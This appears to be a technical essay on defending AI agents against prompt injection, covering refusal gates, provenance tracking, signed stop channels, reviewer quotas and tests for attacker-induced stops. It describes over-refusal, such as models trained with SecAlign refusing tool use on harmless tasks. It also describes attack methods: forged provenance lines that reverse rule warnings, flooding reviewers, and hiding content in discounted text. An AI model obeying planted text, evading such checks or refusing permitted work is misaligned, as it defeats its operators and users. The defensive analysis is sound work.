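These measures work only if the scanner's software detects the refusal. When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a response, the response carries the label "refusal", a policy category such as "cyber", and a sentence of explanation. According to Anthropic's developer page, a refused request in a batch job is still marked as succeeded. If the model itself declines, the reply is ordinary text with no label, so a scanner that checks only for the label would file "I can't help with this" as a finished report.

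A stricter rule is to accept only a verdict in a fixed format and count everything else as "not examined". This prevents misses caused by misreading a refusal. The rule doesn't change how often the gate trips, but recording the reason for each trip makes false ones quicker to diagnose. That would have saved the operator of the Wikipedia agent much of those twelve hours. Because these reasons also help attackers, the full record should go to the operator's logs, not to whoever wrote the text.

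### Retrying with something changed

The same request usually trips the classifier again, so Anthropic advises developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, clear the history, or use another model.

The category and explanation don't identify the passage that tripped the gate, so the software may have to search for it. If one of 16 documents causes the trip, the software can find it in four tests by testing half of them, keeping the half that trips the gate and repeating. For $n$ documents, the search takes about $\log_2 n$ tests. It takes longer if several documents each trip the gate, and it fails if only a combination of them does.

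Some defenses remove suspicious text before the agent reads it. *PISanitizer* (2025) strips instructions out of whatever an agent's tools return. For an agent running on GPT-4o under attack, this filter raised the task completion rate from 40% to 67% and cut the rate of successful hijackings from 48% to 3%. With no attack, however, it lowered the completion rate from 82% to 71%. In 11 of the 13 cases where the filter did damage, it had removed harmless instructions that the task required.

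Results for such tools vary a lot with the attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a sanitizer that missed 0.47% of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark and raised no false alarms, though the paper's subtitle is a question about whether the field needs stronger benchmarks. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested a different tool on attacks that tamper with the user's task. The tool removed the planted text completely in 58.4% of 442 cases and partly in another 12.0%, and it cut legitimate content in 3.8% of runs. All three tests used text meant to hijack the agent. A tool that looks for instructions would probably leave in a document that merely makes an answer look dangerous.

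#### One step or the whole session

Blocking one step and letting the agent continue, as Claude Code does, makes a false trip less disruptive. It also gives a hijacked agent more attempts, so the software needs a limit on repeated blocks.

Continuing doesn't help if the cause of the refusal is still there. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, ran small models on 97 harmless agent tasks, before and after training meant to make them resist planted instructions. With one training method, SecAlign, nearly half of the runs began with the model refusing to use its tools, before it had read any outside content. The surrounding software treated each refusal as an error and tried again until the steps ran out. Mistral-7B failed 99% of the tasks this way, up from 49.5% without the training. (The paper's abstract compares the 99% with 13%, but that is the figure for an untrained Llama model.)

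A retry can instead leave out the suspect material. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a system that detects when a step depends on untrusted content and has the model rewrite that step from trusted context. No attack succeeded in 2,240 attacked runs, and the agents completed their tasks safely in 1,607 of them. Blocking alone was just as secure, but the agents completed far fewer tasks.

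### Who may call a stop

An agent's operator should be able to stop it at any moment without giving web pages the same power. One way to do this is to give stop commands their own channel. The operator's software signs each command with a secret key, and ordinary code checks the signature before any model reads the message. Text in a document fails this check, however urgent it sounds, because its author doesn't have the key. Anthropic's old test string had no such protection and worked as a stop command for anyone who could type it.

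Authentication prevents forged commands, but it can also block warnings from people who notice a real danger. Steinberg and Gal suggest that robots check the speaker's voiceprint where software turns sound into text, because none of their prompt rules could reliably separate planted warnings from real ones. They haven't tested this. A robot with a voiceprint check would ignore a stranger shouting about a fire, so bystanders need another way to intervene, such as a stop button on the robot. An attacker in the room could also press the button, but one working through a hacked transcription service couldn't.

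Quarantine designs also try to keep the model from refusing because of something it read, which a signed channel doesn't do. In CaMeL, one model plans the work from the user's request, and a quarantined model handles untrusted content. Planted text can corrupt a piece of data, but it shouldn't reach the planning model.

The isolation slows agents down and prevents them from completing many legitimate tasks. To the user, a task that the design can't carry out is little better than one that a gate stopped by mistake. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but had a utility of 31.0% on legitimate tasks, and took about 27 seconds per run, compared with 4 for their own system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) cites a similar result for another system with strict rules on information flow. On 21 workplace-chat tasks, the agent completed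 15 without the rules and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7.

#### Where a value came from

Provenance tracking is a less drastic way to separate sources. The software records where each value in a tool call came from, such as the user's request, the company's address book or a stranger's email.

Sequeira and colleagues give the example of a user who sometimes wants to email Lily. An attacker plants an instruction to email her when the user has only asked the agent to delete a calendar entry. A list of allowed addresses must either include Lily and let the attack through, or exclude her and block legitimate tasks. The researchers' system, Agent-Sentry, detects that the address came from untrusted content. It then has a model compare the email with the user's request, and the model blocks the email because the user never asked for one.

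They report both failure rates under several conditions:

| Test | Legitimate runs blocked | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Their own benchmark | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Two outside benchmarks, without training on them | 35.6% | 9.1% |
| The same two, after training on part of them | 30.9% | 8.8% |
| The same two, with simple rules in place of the trained classifier | 12.9% | 6.8% |
| The same two, with rules fitted to the very runs used in the test | 4.9% | 5.7% |

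The paper's abstract reports the last row, which is the least informative about new tasks. The outside benchmarks contain only 126 legitimate runs, so those figures are rough, but a rise from 3.6% to about a third is too large to be chance. Many of the unfamiliar tasks required the agent to act on whatever a document contained, so legitimate values came from documents, just as planted ones did.

Attackers can also forge provenance. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a planted line formatted like a data record made a rule treat an unfamiliar value as already known. This reversed 94% of the rule's warnings in banking tasks and 99% in office tasks. A hardened version of the rule reduced both figures to zero without changing detection or false alarms. *AGATE* (2026), which describes another provenance system, identifies two remaining problems: agents rewrite values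 as they pass them along, and they often reuse outside content legitimately.

### Judging the action, with trusted context

A gate that judges only the proposed action is less exposed to planted text. Claude Code's classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, works this way. Anthropic reports that adding the agent's own text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Without them, though, the classifier sometimes can't check a detail. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

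Without context, harmless actions can look dangerous. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared checks on a robot's instructions with checks on its planned actions. Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.68% of harmless instructions but 18.39% of harmless plans, plausibly because plans contain many verbs that seem risky by themselves. For another guard, EMBGuard, adding the robot's camera image reduced false alarms on plans from 26.76% to 18.12%, but the paper links this to a weaker safety signal that also lets attacks through.

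The gate needs context, preferably from a source the attacker can't write to. When Anthropic strengthened its classifier, it supplied facts that the software looks up itself and that a stranger's web page can't easily change, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

#### Training against false alarms

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model on sets of examples that share a history up to a risky step. In one version the agent takes the harmful action, in another it declines, and in a third it recognises the risk and finishes the task safely. The guard therefore couldn't score well by flagging every history that contains hostile text. Training also gave more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the guard was judging worse at the time. On two agent benchmarks, StepGuard reduced successful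 attacks by 77.3% on average, while the task completion rate fell by 2.8 percentage points.

Detectors that judge text alone have done worse. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested one that did almost perfectly on data like its training set but flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. No threshold gave any of the three detectors they trained both good detection and a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a lower false-alarm rate, 5.7%, for a layered defence on ordinary retrieved documents. Most of these false alarms came from legitimate text that reads like instructions,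 such as technical documentation describing system commands.

Training can make a model miss more attacks and also refuse more harmless text. In a separate test by Li and Zhao, Llama 3 8B refused 82.7% of difficult attacks and no harmless technical texts. After SecAlign training, it refused 26.7% of the attacks and 24.6% of the harmless texts. They think the model had learned to react to suspicious words instead of harmful intent, and *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. The damage isn't inevitable, since Meta's own version of SecAlign lowered a newer Llama model's task completion rate by only about one percentage point.

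### Time limits and reversible actions

A cap on the gate's computing time prevents an attacker from delaying it indefinitely. Filtering out the delaying text beforehand is unlikely to work. In *From Shield to Target*, a standard detector rated the planted texts less than 0.1% likely to be attacks.

The remaining choice is whether to allow or block an action when time runs out, and this can depend on whether the action can be undone. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. In the shopping experiment, this rule would have let the agent keep searching after a timeout but not place the order. It reduces false trips on reversible actions and adds misses only where somebody can repair the damage. Nobody seems to have measured how it performs under attack.

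Ordinary software should decide which actions count as reversible, because a model could be talked into the wrong answer. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system from Amazon that works this way. The agent may read files, save work locally and make edits that the system can undo, all without approval. Most other actions go to a second model that has no tools, which works with the agent to find a reversible way to do the same work. If they don't find one, a person decides whether to allow the action, based on a description of its effect instead of the raw command.

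Some actions that seem harmless can't be undone. Fetching a web page seems only to read information, but the address can carry a stolen password to whoever runs the site. L3M therefore exempts web requests from review only within limits that a person set in advance.

### Alarms and quotas

An agent that averages 12 accidental false trips a year has about a 3% chance of one on any given day. If the trips are independent, an alarm set at three trips a day would go off by accident less than once in 400 years. Real trips cluster, so accidental alarms would be more frequent than that. The alarm would catch the attacker who trips the gate 24 times in a day by the third trip. An attacker who causes one trip a week would stay below the limit, so the operator needs a second count over several months.

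The alarm prompts the operator to look for a common source of the refusals, but it doesn't prevent misses or false trips. It works only if the software counts refusals separately from errors. If the operator responds by switching the gate off, the attacker's false trips will have led the agent to miss real dangers.

Limiting how many cases each source can send helps protect human reviewers from being overwhelmed. Suppose a reviewer can clear 60 cases an hour and normally gets 30. An attacker who adds 60 more an hour would overwhelm the reviewer. If each source is limited to five cases an hour, an attacker with one source can raise the load only to 35, which increases the average time to a decision from 2 minutes to 2.4. The attacker would need about six sources to overwhelm the reviewer. How much protection the limit gives depends on what a source costs, since web pages are nearly free but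 verified company accounts aren't.

Cases above the quota must stay blocked. Otherwise, an attacker could use up the quota with harmless cases and then send the dangerous one. The software can group the blocked cases so that one decision covers all of them. Honest users are still affected when an attacker writes on a page that many people's agents read, because their cases share the page's quota and stay blocked once it is used up.

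Sending reviewers fewer cases also helps. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes agents that need approval only for tool calls that fail a check on where information came from. The agents' planning takes the rules into account, so they can avoid unnecessary violations. Raising the alarm threshold is less promising. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), between 39.4% and 57.9% of safety monitors' alarms were false, and the false alarms often had much the same scores as the true ones.

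### Can an attacker hide behind the discount?

Attackers can exploit any rule for discounting suspicious text by making dangerous content look like the text an agent discounts. If a scanner ignores talk of weapons in comments, somebody can put real weapons instructions there. The robots that ignored audio also ignored nearly all genuine spoken warnings.

An agent can use text as evidence without letting the text alone stop it. When a robot reads a warning about an overheating motor, it can check the motor's temperature and use that reading to decide whether to stop. If a package contains a comment about weapons, the agent can send the package to another scanner. In both cases, an attacker who imitates harmless text still has to get past the second check.

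That reply fails when there is no second check. For example, a shout about smoke in the next room may be the only sign of a fire. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of false statements planted in an agent's memory, likewise argues that text screening generally needs evidence from outside the text to tell a false claim from a true one.

The decision then depends on costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the warning is genuine, $C$ the cost of a needless stop and $L$ the loss from ignoring a real danger. Stopping is worthwhile if:

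$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

Suppose a needless stop wastes an hour of work and a missed danger destroys 99 hours of work. The agent should stop if the warning has more than a 1% chance of being true, and an attacker can easily make a warning that plausible. But if the agent can pause safely for one minute while somebody checks, the threshold falls to about 0.02%. The agent can then pause for even very doubtful warnings, and each false one wastes a minute instead of an hour. This is the strongest argument for short, reversible stops, though it doesn't help a robot that can't pause safely or an agent that is containing a break-in.

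### Testing for induced trips

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the agent to do what the attacker wants. *Utility Under Attack* argues that this rate can't distinguish an agent that resisted an attack from one that the attack made useless. For example, an agent that halts whenever it reads a sentence planted by an attacker would get a perfect score.

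Some tests also report utility under attack, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes while somebody is attacking it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) explicitly counts it as a failure if the agent detects the attack but doesn't finish the task. One of the comparisons comes from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which tested a provenance policy and a stricter information-flow policy, both on top of AgentDojo's built-in defence:

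| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o) | 82% | 40% |
| *PISanitizer* (GPT-4o) | 71% | 67% |
| AgentDojo's built-in defence | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| The same, with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| The same, with the information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Rewriting steps from trusted context | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The set-ups differ between papers, so the gap within each row is more informative than a comparison between papers. A test has to report both columns because a policy can have no gap and still fail most tasks. The information-flow policy, for example, completes as many tasks under attack as without one, but it completes few in either case.

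These figures don't give a rate of induced trips. A task can fail because a gate stopped it, the attacker hijacked the agent, or the agent made an ordinary mistake. The attackers were also trying to hijack the agent, and an attacker who wanted the agent to stop would write different text.

A better test would include both harmless and dangerous tasks and run each one twice, once with clean content and once with text planted to cause a stop. This would measure false trips and misses, both with and without an attack. The induced-trip rate is the share of harmless tasks that pass the gate with clean content but not with the planted text. Because agents vary from run to run, testers should repeat the clean version and subtract the trips that appear there by chance. They also need the recorded reason for each stop so that they don't count crashes as trips.

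The strength of the attack matters too, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) shows a simple way to report it. It counts guards' false alarms on harmless prompts that contain one, two or three suspicious words. The false-alarm rate for the guard Granite rose from 1.77% with one word to 10.62% with three, while two other guards stayed at zero. The same table should include missed dangers, because a guard that never flags anything would also have no false alarms. A test of induced trips could vary the number of planted passages, then let an attacker who knows the defence rewrite them after each failed attempt.
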